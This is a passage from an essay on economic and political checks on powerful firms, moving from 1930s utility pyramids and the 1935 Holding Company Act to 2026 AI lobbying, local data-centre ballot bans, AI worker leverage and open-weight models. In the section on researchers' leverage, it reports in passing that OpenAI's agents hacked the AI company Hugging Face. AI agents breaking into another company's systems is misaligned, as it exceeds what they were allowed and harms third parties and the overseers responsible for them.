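The person at the top controls a $100 million utility with less than $200,000. Most of the other investors have put in far more money but have no say.

Pyramids also magnified profits and losses. Suppose the utility earns $8 million a year and owes $4 million of that to its bondholders and preferred shareholders. The holding company directly above it receives half of the rest, $2 million, pays $0.5 million to its own bondholders and preferred shareholders, and has $1.5 million left. If the utility's earnings fall by a quarter, to $6 million, the holding company receives $1 million and has $0.5 million left, a drop of two-thirds. This magnification is why pyramids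 did so well in the boom and so badly after 1929.

State regulators set local utilities' prices but had little power over parent companies in other states. A parent could charge its utilities high fees for engineering or management, and the utilities could ask the regulator to let them pass the fees on to customers. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate the price of electricity sold across its border. No federal agency regulated those prices either, a gap that only Congress could close.

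### The publicity campaign

Voters in many towns had one alternative, to have the town supply the electricity itself. The industry worked hard to discredit this idea. The Federal Trade Commission began investigating the holding companies in 1928 at the Senate's request and collected thousands of pages of evidence about their publicity.

The National Electric Light Association, the industry's main trade body, supported information committees across the country. The committees sent newspapers ready-made articles, paid professors for lectures and research, and pressed publishers to change school textbooks that portrayed public ownership favorably. Utilities sold shares to their customers, both to raise money and to give voters a reason to oppose public ownership. The association's managing director told colleagues not to worry about the cost of publicity because the public would pay, which was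 largely true if regulators counted it as an ordinary business expense.

Nobody can say how many votes the campaign changed. Many people had sincere doubts about public ownership, and private companies were extending service and cutting prices during the 1920s. The commission's evidence is much stronger on the companies' actions than on their effects. Unlike the Chilean landlords, the companies could not find out how their customers voted, so they had to persuade them.

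### The 1935 Act and rural electrification

The most famous holding-company pyramid belonged to Samuel Insull, whose Middle West Utilities served customers in about 30 states. It went into receivership in 1932, and many small investors lost their savings. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and empowered the commission to break up groups whose parts did not form a connected regional system. The Act also limited the number of holding-company layers allowed above a local utility.

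Companies fought the clause they called the bill's "death sentence", and Congress received a great many telegrams against it. A Pennsylvania congressman grew suspicious when he received hundreds from one small town. A Senate inquiry led by Hugo Black found that the industry's agents had arranged many of the messages and had signed some with the names of people who knew nothing about them. The lobbying still had some effect. The House rejected the strictest version of the clause, and the final law let a company keep more than one system in limited circumstances.

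Several political conditions made the reform possible. The crash had left many middle-class shareholders, whom the industry had recruited as allies, with a grievance. The Trade Commission had spent seven years collecting evidence, so Congress did not have to rely on the companies for facts. President Franklin Roosevelt had campaigned on the issue, and his party gained seats in the 1934 midterm elections. The bill's sponsors, Burton Wheeler of Montana and Sam Rayburn of Texas, represented states where many rural voters had no electricity.

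The companies also had less leverage than in 1928. They could not move power stations and lines to another country, and the Depression had already cut their investment, so the government had little left to lose if they refused to build. Lindblom's account of structural power implies that this was a favourable time to regulate them. A similar bill might well have failed during the boom, even with the same evidence.

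Enforcing the law took much longer than passing it. Most large companies at first refused to register, and the Supreme Court upheld the registration requirement only in 1938. In 1946 it upheld the power to break up the groups. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Congress repealed the Act in 2005, after supporters of repeal had argued for decades that other regulation made it unnecessary.

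In 1935 only about one American farm in ten had electricity from a power line, compared with about nine in ten homes in towns and cities. Breaking up utility pyramids did not extend lines to the other farms. Private utilities argued that farms were too far apart and would use too little power to repay the cost. Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration that May, and it soon began making low-interest loans to cooperatives owned and run by their customers. Some utilities responded by building lines to the farms in an area that were most profitable to serve, so that a planned cooperative would be left with the rest.

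About nine farms in ten had electricity by the mid-1950s. Rising farm incomes and cheaper equipment would have brought power to some of them anyway, but the cooperatives showed that the utilities had underestimated demand. They also gave rural customers an alternative, since a utility that refused to serve an area could now expect its residents to set up their own service.

### Outside options and secret votes

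People in these cases differed in whether they could get what they needed elsewhere and whether they could vote without the owner's knowledge or consent.

| Case | Outside option | Free and secret vote | What limited the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigated estates | Usually poor | Usually no vote at all | Pumps and, in some countries, land reform |
| Chilean estates before 1958 | Other work, mostly worse | No | The official ballot |
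| US coal towns | Other mines, except in a slump | In law, but not always in practice | Competition for miners, then unions and federal law |
| United Fruit in Costa Rica | Other work within reach | In law from the 1920s | Competition for workers, strikes and government bargaining |
| US electricity | Good for many factories, poor for households | For most, though not for most Black Southerners | Congress, regulators and cooperatives |

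People with a good alternative got better terms from the owner. Coal miners got tolerable prices and banana workers got schools because their employers would otherwise have lost them. Having an alternative did much less for their political freedom. Miners who could choose among a dozen mines still could not invite a union organiser to most of them, because the owners competed for labour but were united in opposing unions.

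The secret ballot worked in the opposite way, leaving Chilean workers' jobs unchanged but stopping landlords from using those jobs to decide elections. American households in 1935 had no other electricity supplier, but they could still vote for a Congress that broke up the utilities' parent groups. Voting was slower than leaving. A miner could change employers in a week, whereas the Act came seven years after the Trade Commission began its inquiry, and the Supreme Court did not settle the matter for another eleven years.

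The miners and banana workers had leverage because the companies needed their labour. An owner of AI compute that can do most of the work has no reason to build a school to keep its workers, even if they can easily leave. If AI replaces labour on that scale, the protection that Fishback and Méndez and Van Patten describe would be among the first to disappear. People would then be more like the electricity customers of 1935, who had little economic leverage but could still vote.

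Compute owners are harder to regulate than those utilities were in one respect, because they can build their next data centres in another country. They may also learn more about voters. Chilean landlords lost control of their workers' votes when they could no longer see the ballots, but a company or government that holds people's messages and searches could use AI to guess fairly well how they vote. A guess is weaker than proof, and most firms would lose customers if they acted on it. People whose job or income depends on that company or government might still be careful, and election laws that protect only the ballot paper would not help them.

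## Election money, votes and local bans on data centres

Like the electricity customers of 1935, Americans in November 2026 could use their votes. They could vote against politicians who sided with the AI industry and, in some towns, directly on data centres. These votes test citizens' influence over the state, while the industry's political spending affects the state's influence over the firms.

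### How AI money entered politics

Much of the money went through super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules that leave companies free to develop AI. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic and Dario Amodei. The spending figures below come from NDTV Profit, except the higher estimate for Elon Musk, which comes from Mother Jones.

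| Group or donor | Spending on the 2026 elections | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | light federal AI rules |
| Public First | more than $63 million | stricter AI rules |
| Fairshake | $166 million | policies that favour cryptocurrency |
| Elon Musk | $445 million to $474 million | Republicans and conservative causes, as well as some pro-AI candidates |

Musk spent about four times as much as the two AI groups combined. He controls a company that owns a large amount of AI compute, but most of his money supported a party and its wider programme. Adding it to the AI total would therefore greatly exaggerate what the industry spent on AI policy.

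Leading the Future and Public First disagree about regulation, but both promote AI and rely largely on money from the technology industry. Neither was an obvious ally for residents who wanted fewer data centres. Some people also distrust Anthropic's motives. In 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, accused the company of using fear to get rules that would suit it.

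Leading the Future's donors want a single federal law to replace state AI laws. Following one set of rules would cost companies less than following fifty, but a federal law would also take decisions away from the state legislatures that have been most willing to regulate. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though he cannot repeal them himself.

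Some firms could also put their case to the president in person. Amazon, Google and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Jensen Huang, who had access to Trump that hardly any voter has, spent months urging him to let Nvidia sell better chips to China. In December Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200 to approved customers, but only if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

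### What the campaign money achieved

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 won. Public First backed 17, and 10 won. NDTV Profit published these results while two of Leading the Future's races were still too close to call. It also noted that many of the group's candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI.

A group can easily achieve a high success rate in this way. Suppose it backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 per cent chance of winning and 8 who each have an even chance. It should expect about 43 of the 48 to win even if its money changes nothing. Public First's lower rate doesn't show that its money was wasted either, because it may have chosen harder races. To measure the effect of the spending, researchers would need to know how the same candidates would have done without it.

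Leading the Future's best-known success came in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. It spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the main author of New York's law on advanced AI. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. The spending against him might still make a legislator in another state hesitate to write an AI law.

But other legislators had reason to be encouraged, because Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the country's most far-reaching state AI laws, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Bores's defeat also provoked a reaction against Leading the Future. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would give no more.

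Support from a super PAC does not guarantee that a candidate will win or do what its donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. It also spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina.

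Donors may get more for their money after the election, when they want to stop a bill. Most federal laws need a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so a company that persuades 41 senators can block a stricter law. The 60-vote requirement also makes it harder for Leading the Future to get the federal law it wants. If neither side can find 60 votes, the states keep their own laws.

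### Whether policy follows the wealthy

A larger body of research examines whether American policy reflects what ordinary citizens want at all. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. They compared support among people on middle incomes with support among people at the 90th percentile, added the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years.

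Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when one in five affluent people favoured it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did. Once they had allowed for the views of affluent people and interest groups, support among people on middle incomes made almost no difference. They argued that ordinary citizens often get what they want, but mainly because affluent people want it too.

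Omar Bashir replied in 2015 that the statistical model explained only 7.4 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The views of the two income groups were also so closely correlated that the method could easily miss real influence by the middle-income group. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien counted only the cases in which majorities of the two groups disagreed. The affluent got their way in about 98 of these 185 cases (53 per cent), and the middle-income group in about 87.

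Many of those disagreements were small, however. If 52 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of the other favour a policy, either outcome will please about half of each group. In his book *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens had looked at questions on which the two groups' support differed by at least ten percentage points. On those questions, middle-income opinion had little or no relation to the outcome.

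These studies provide only limited evidence about AI firms. The affluent in the data are the top tenth of earners, millions of households that include many doctors and managers but very few owners of technology companies. The period studied also ended before court decisions in 2010 made super PACs possible. The results on interest groups are more relevant, because business groups had influence of their own even after Gilens and Page controlled for what affluent citizens wanted.

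Gilens and Page also found that the American political system favours the status quo. Even when 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, they got it only about 43 per cent of the time. This bias helps opponents of a stricter federal AI law, who win if Congress does nothing. It also helps opponents of a new data centre, because the project usually needs a permit, rezoning or a tax agreement and often fails if the town does nothing. This may be one reason citizens have had more success against data centres than against the companies that own them.

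### The local votes of November 2026

Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American politics, counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November. The side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), published on 6 November. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives the same result with all 41 counted, though local officials still had to certify it.

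Other totals differ mainly because people counted at different times or included different measures. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, who write for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, reported 44 wins out of 47 while votes on eight measures were still coming in. By 8 November Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, had 46 of 47. He included seven moratoria in Maine, where Ballotpedia had three, which accounts for most of the gap between the two counts. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, also gives 46 of 47, but that is Ballotpedia's figure for the whole year, made up of the 41 November measures and six earlier ones. The figure of 40 of 41 is the best documented, because Ballotpedia published what each type of measure did:

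| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 |
| Banned some data centres, usually large ones | 12 |
| Paused development for six months | 3 |
| Required public votes, zoning or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Rejected rezoning or another step towards construction | 6 |
| Opposed data centres in an advisory vote | 9 |

Nine of the 40 victories therefore had no legal force. Mother Jones overstates the result when it reports that voters everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, either banned data centres or halted all planned ones.

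In Lundry's count, the side that wanted restrictions typically won about 77 per cent of the vote. It did best when voters could picture the project, averaging 81 per cent on advisory questions about whether people wanted data centres, compared with 51 per cent on procedural rules that never mentioned them. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, where the measure would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. About 75 per cent of the town's 430 voters rejected it.

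These places are not a fair sample of American towns. Residents had started more than half of the measures, usually because a company wanted to build nearby, so many voters had already heard the case against data centres. The 47 measures in Lundry's count drew about 260,000 votes in total, and a resident of Wilmington, Ohio, could vote on four of them, whereas more than 100 million people vote in a typical midterm election.

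Ohio had 21 of the measures. Many of its cities banned data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, a limit that allows conventional data centres but excludes the huge campuses used for AI. At the ratio of chips to power estimated earlier for CoreWeave, 25 megawatts would run about 24,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the world total.

In Ohio, voters in Piqua also recalled three city commissioners, with at least 70 per cent in favour of each recall, and voters in Urbana recalled their mayor with 73 per cent in favour, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). In Ashville, 82 per cent voted against an agreement with the developer EdgeConneX. Wilmington's voters overturned the rezoning of more than 500 acres. The developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier, so the vote did not stop the original project, but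 it means another developer would have to request rezoning again.

Several Ohio cities wrote their bans into their charters, which a council cannot change without another public vote. A state government may still overrule a city, as happened in Texas after Denton voters banned fracking for oil and gas in November 2014 with 59 per cent of the vote. The following May, Governor Greg Abbott signed a law that prevented Texas cities from enforcing such bans. A legislature would take a bigger political risk by overriding data centre bans in 2027, because opposition to data centres is not confined to a few towns.

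### How much data centres affected the election

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23 per cent of people in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. In a separate question, 76 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Lundry, however, describes the first question as being about AI and data centres. If Lundry is right, the 56 per cent who answered "crucial" or "major" may include people who were worried about losing their jobs to AI and had no opinion on data centres.

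In an NBC poll before the election, only 3 per cent chose data centres as the country's most important issue. When voters could call many issues important, about 90 per cent told NBC that government corruption was a crucial or major factor, and 89 per cent said the same of the cost of living. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that almost nobody would have chosen data centres two years earlier, and that many people who named the cost of living were probably thinking partly of their electricity bills.

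The survey company TrueDot tested the effect of question wording by randomly splitting its respondents into two groups. It asked the first group how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the second group whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. In total, 33 per cent of the second group reported an influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and might have preferred a low figure, but the 24-point gap comes from comparing two random halves of the same sample. A similar effect could have raised NBC's 56 per cent.

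Opposition to local data centres is much better established, and it crosses party lines. CBS's exit poll found that 87 per cent of Democrats, 78 per cent of independents and 62 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports majority opposition in cities, suburbs and rural areas. Most Republicans who disliked data centres still voted Republican.

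Several winning Democrats had campaigned against data centres. Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, the "face of data centers" and beat him by about five points in Ohio. Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott in Texas. Slade and colleagues found at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had supported a federal moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans, but they do not say how many supporters lost. Democrats did so well that year that any position many of them held would have had a long list of winners. CBS News (2026) attributes their success mainly to President Trump's unpopularity and the state of the economy.

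A survey of 1,000 Americans in August provides better evidence that the issue helped Democrats. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for their party, ideology and background. But people may have adopted the view of a candidate they already liked, so the link does not prove that data centres changed their vote.

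However, Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. This may be because they used the issue in harder races. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres by then, which left Democrats with little to attack. If so, voters had already had some influence that the final vote does not show. In 2025 Abbott wanted Texas to be the centre of AI development, but by election day he had largely adopted his opponent's position.

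### Promised and enacted limits

Politicians who promise a moratorium may lack the power to impose one, and a pause that a governor announces may have gaps. The main policies had reached very different stages by November 2026:

| Policy | Stage | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio city bans | Voters approved them | New data centres, usually those above 25 megawatts |
| Maine town moratoria | Voters approved them | Development for 180 days |
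| Local ban in Kansas | Voters approved it | Data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, for ten years |
| New York moratorium | The governor imposed it in the summer | New data centres while the pause lasts |
| Texas permit pause | Abbott announced it, but the state kept issuing some permits | New permits |
| Texas moratorium | Hinojosa promised it | Nothing yet |
| Ohio constitutional ban | Campaigners are collecting signatures | Nothing yet |
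| Federal moratorium | Some members of the new Congress support it | Nothing yet |

The advocacy group Public Citizen discovered that an automatic system in Texas was still issuing permits after Abbott's announcement, and the state then shut the system down. Reports differ about what Hinojosa intends. Slade and colleagues say she promised an immediate moratorium on new approvals and construction. Mint describes a milder policy, in which existing permits would stay valid and new ones would require more local control and more concessions from developers. Democrats won only one chamber of the Texas legislature, so she will need Republican support for any new law.

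Most of the local bans affect only future projects. WVXU expects Ohio projects that are already permitted or under construction to go ahead largely as planned. State law often protects approvals already granted. More than 200 projects were under construction or planned in Ohio, so even a successful campaign for a constitutional ban might come too late to stop many of them.

Local opposition was already stopping some construction before these votes. Heatmap, an energy news and data company, counted at least 25 American projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after residents objected. The projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, about two and a half times what OpenAI was using at the end of that year. Data Center Watch, a research project, found that local opposition blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025.

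Neither figure measures how much compute the country lost, because developers often propose more sites than they expect to use and may build the same capacity elsewhere. The elections may have a larger effect. Slade and colleagues say that six winning governors who support moratoria threaten "the 41 percent of America's data centers awaiting construction". The 41 percent is an estimate of what the governors might stop, and nobody yet knows how much they will stop.

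### Who gains if construction slows

A town that refuses a data centre avoids its noise, water use and effect on electricity bills, but a ban does not change who owns existing compute or who may use it. Residents of Trenton, Ohio, approved a ban with 80 per cent of the vote, but they still have no say over whether a cloud company lets a police force analyse phone records on its machines. Employers can also still rent computers to replace their staff.

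Bans might even help the largest current owners, as Mint argues. National Law Review reports early market commentary that data centres with power and permits are becoming more valuable because they will face fewer new competitors. Suppose an owner has 100 units of compute, each of which rents for 10 and costs 6 to run and replace. Its profit is 400, and 20 more units at the same rent would raise that to 480. If a ban prevents the expansion and the shortage raises the rent to 11, the 100 existing units make a profit of 500. The owner is better off with the ban if the rent rises above 10.8.

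A new company with no existing units that planned to build the same 20 would lose its entire profit of 80. Developers that rent their compute, such as OpenAI, would also lose, because they would pay more for it and find it harder to expand. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need, and asked lawmakers for rules that would protect residents. The timing suggests that voters had some leverage over the company, though the promise has not yet affected anyone's bill.

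Bans also benefit present owners only if they reduce total construction. If companies build in the next county or abroad instead, supply recovers and the owners lose most of the gain from higher rents, while residents near the new sites bear the noise and water use. Bans in a few towns are unlikely to raise rents much, but a moratorium across several large states could.

The Week's *Data centers* reports that shares in AI companies fell sharply after the election. This is weak evidence against the argument that bans help large owners, because investors may also have expected higher taxes and stricter regulation, and AI companies include chipmakers, which sell less when construction slows. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet could benefit from the bans even if other effects of the election hurt them.

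By late November, voters had blocked some data centres and removed officials, and politicians of both parties had changed their positions. There was not yet good evidence that the November votes had driven construction abroad or raised the price of compute. Rents for AI servers were already rising before the election, so a further increase would not by itself show that the bans caused it. A better test would compare the growth of computing capacity in states with and without moratoria over the next few years, and check whether neighbouring states gained the capacity that states with moratoria lost.

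## Workers, customers and rival suppliers as checks on firms

Employees, customers and competitors can put pressure on a firm directly, whereas local bans do not affect the machines it already has. This pressure mainly affects the link from the state to the firms, because a company that might lose staff or customers is less free to make demands of a government.

### Countervailing power

Economists traditionally expected competitors to restrain a powerful company. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *American Capitalism* (1952) that in industries with a few large sellers, most of the restraint came from organised workers and large buyers. He called this countervailing power. In the chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), he explained that a company with market power makes extra profit, which gives the people who deal with it a reason to organise and claim a share.

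In the early 1920s, American steelworkers worked 72 hours a week, with a 24-hour stretch every two weeks when they changed shifts. A customer who disliked one steel mill could buy from another, but a worker usually could not move. Galbraith thought this imbalance led to the steelworkers' union. Chain stores played a similar role for shoppers by putting pressure on suppliers. A large chain could make its own goods, promise all its business to one supplier in return for a lower price, or keep suppliers unsure of its next order.

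The theory of countervailing power was controversial from the start. *Countervailing Power* (Snyder 2008) reviews evidence that large buyers often pay less, but studies of medicines and hospital services found such discounts only where suppliers competed. In some models, stronger buyers can even raise the prices consumers pay.

Galbraith pointed out that buyers lose this power when demand exceeds supply, because a seller can then replace any customer who leaves. Workers are in a better position at such times. In 2026 AI companies were short of both compute and skilled researchers, which gave their researchers more leverage over them and their customers less.

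### What AI researchers can withhold

Few people can train a leading AI model. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that a company would have to negotiate if a dozen of its top researchers threatened to leave. US labour law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even without a recognised union. The law would not protect a strike over the general dangers of AI, but according to the post, a company would be unlikely to dismiss dozens of people it could hardly replace.

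OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how strong a threat to leave can be. More than 700 of about 770 employees said they might move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. Microsoft had offered them jobs, which gave them an excellent alternative to staying. They were also defending their chief executive, so the episode does not show that staff could force him to change course.

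The largest joint statement by AI employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked much less of their employers. A copy saved by akrolsmir (2026) lists 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, as of 28 July 2026, the day the statement appeared. The statement, quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development, but it does not ask any company to slow down now. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement shows that many employees were worried, but they did not threaten to withhold anything.

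In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", some employees urged executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards, according to the Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Within days, Altman told employees that OpenAI would slow down if its rivals did too, and Amodei publicly called for slower progress. Staff pressure may have contributed, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had already suggested pacing development in July, after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

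The companies also feared that an agreement to slow down together would break antitrust law. Astral Codex Ten suggests that employee groups at rival companies could agree to refuse the same kind of research, because the law treats agreements between unions more leniently, though it says some of these agreements would be borderline legal. Without such an agreement, a strike at one company would mostly help its competitors.

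### Protests over military contracts

Staff have opposed military work for longer, with declining success. In the table, the information on 2018 and the joint letter comes from Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire*, that on 2024 from The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), and that on Google's classified contract from Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

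| Year | What employees did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Thousands at Google protested against Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon | Google let the contract expire and published ethical principles |
| 2024 | Google staff protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel | Google fired 28 of them |
| 2026 | Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI staff asked their companies to keep limits on military AI | Both companies reached agreements with the Pentagon, and OpenAI said it had kept its own restrictions |
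| 2026 | More than 600 at Google opposed a contract for classified work | Google went ahead |

Even the success of 2018 was temporary. Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its website in February 2025. By 2026, the Pentagon also had similar agreements with OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, so it could manage without Google. The joint letter accused officials of making each company fear that the other would give in. Signing together was a sensible response, but it could work only if staff at every likely supplier joined.

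Google DeepMind's British staff are seeking a more formal say. In May, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union's members there, who were only part of the workforce, voted to seek recognition. *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (Alliance News, 2026) reports that Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediator. In November, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on a WIRED article. A new law had meanwhile given unions the right to enter workplaces, and *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google would admit recruiters from another union, Prospect.

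Google DeepMind employees in the UK want the right to refuse military projects, but Google argues that they can bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) reports that British law limits unions' influence to matters such as working conditions, and that a union might lead Google to slow its British investment. If the British government feared such a slowdown, Google's structural power could help the company against its own staff.

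Some employees have discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop improving important products such as Gemini, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Sofia Liguori's resignation may already have had some effect. She left DeepMind over its military contracts and published a clause that banned researchers for life from disparaging the company. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind was looking to change the clause.

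### When AI does the research

Even a short strike by researchers could hurt an AI developer. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a developer that made no progress for that long could lose its lead over models that anyone can download.

Workers have less leverage if AI can carry on without them. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote most of the code merged into its codebase. Lovely argues in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that researchers who succeed in automating AI research will lose their leverage before everyone else does. But writing code is only part of research. If AI does nine-tenths of a project but ten people must still choose the experiments and check the results, those ten can still stop the whole project. They may have more leverage than a larger team had, until AI can do their part too.

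### Builders, guards and power workers

Construction workers have the most leverage while a data centre is unfinished. If a company has borrowed $10 billion to build one, a strike that delays its opening by a month costs $42 million in interest at 5 per cent, or $125 million at the 15 per cent that some neoclouds faced in 2026. On a site with 1,500 workers, that is $28,000 to $83,000 per worker, before counting lost rent from customers. Skilled electricians are also hard to replace quickly during a building boom. But construction workers depend on further building for their jobs, so they are more likely to use this leverage for better pay than to limit what the company does with its compute.

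A small number of power workers could shut down a running data centre, and their skills are hard to replace. But the shutdown would often cut off homes and hospitals too, which would turn the public against them. In the United States, the president can ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days if it endangers national health or safety. A company can also reduce its dependence on the grid by building its own generators, though it still needs people to run them.

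Security guards are easier to replace. About 14,000 security officers at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce authorised a strike in September 2026, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). They work for outside agencies, and a walkout would affect offices more than computing, though it could still embarrass the companies or disrupt their staff's work.

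### Customers who can cancel

OpenAI and Anthropic need money from subscriptions and business contracts to pay for rented compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its compute spending was expected to double to about $6 billion in the second quarter. Anthropic must pay for most of its planned infrastructure even if the capacity goes unused, so a sudden loss of customers would hurt it financially.

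A subscriber can cancel a monthly plan and switch to a rival's model the same day. But at $20 a month, 1.25 million subscribers would have to cancel to cut a firm's annual revenue of $30 billion by 1 per cent. A large business can withhold far more revenue on its own, though switching is usually harder for it. Tools such as Cursor, which offer models from several developers, make switching easier.

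In 2026, AI developers could quickly replace many of the customers they lost. Epoch AI links the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic to a rise of around 30 per cent in the price of renting AI chips that year. When customers are waiting for capacity, a boycott mostly frees capacity for other customers. A boycott would be much more effective if companies had built too many data centres and needed to fill them.

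Businesses can also buy models through cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock, which are the nearest equivalent to Galbraith's chain stores. These services buy on a large scale and can bargain with developers. But Microsoft and Amazon are also among the largest owners of compute, so their bargaining may limit OpenAI's power while adding to their own.

### The need for solvent consumers

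Some people expect AI companies to protect ordinary incomes out of self-interest, because somebody has to buy what the machines produce. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) warn large technology companies in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that economic distortions from AI could impoverish their customers. In a precedent from the Depression, American reforms that set a wage floor also addressed the shortage of purchasing power (Mother Jones, 2006).

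A single company has little reason to raise pay to increase its own sales. If it pays its workers an extra $100 million and they spend 2 per cent of it on the company's products, it gets back only $2 million in sales. Companies would have to raise pay together, or a government or union would have to make them.

Even as a group, AI companies might not gain from funding their customers' incomes if people no longer worked. Suppose a government taxes the companies 100 and gives the money to people with no other income, who spend it all on the companies' products. The companies get their 100 back, but they have in effect given the products away. They lose little if their machines would otherwise have stood idle, as many factories did in the Depression. If they have another use for the machines, they lose whatever they could have made instead.

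The Intelligence Curse, by Drago and Laine, argues that much of the economy could eventually run without ordinary consumers, with firms selling to one another instead. A mine could sell metal to a robot maker, which could sell robots to a power company, which could supply electricity to the mine and a data centre. Owners could use the remaining output for their own security and luxuries, or for projects as large as settling Mars.

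The argument that companies could do without mass consumers assumes that machines can do nearly all the work and that a few owners want enough to keep them busy. Those who claim that companies need consumers assume instead that mass markets will remain the most profitable use of the machines. This second assumption fits the present well, since Google and Meta pay for much of their compute with advertising, and advertisers want to reach people who can afford to buy. Consumers may therefore have some leverage during the transition to a fully automated economy, but they would lose it once the transition was complete, when they would need it most.

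### Open-weight models

Customers can bargain better if they have a free model to fall back on, and a single developer can give everyone that alternative by publishing a good one. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by four months since January 2026, slightly longer than the lag it found in October 2025. The average gap is 8 points on Epoch's index of capabilities, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

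Users of an open-weight model still have to own or rent compute to run it. Suppose an open-weight model does work worth 80 to a customer, a closed model does work worth 100, and each needs compute that rents for 50. The open-weight model leaves the customer with 30, so the closed model's developer can charge at most 70, of which it keeps 20 after paying for compute. If the rent rises to 65, the developer can charge up to 85 and still keep 20. The customer is left with 15, and the owner of the compute receives the 15 that the customer loses.

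A better open-weight model, worth 95, would reduce the developer's margin to 5 but not lower the rent. Vincent and colleagues likewise warn that open models may not spread power if profiting from them takes a lot of capital.

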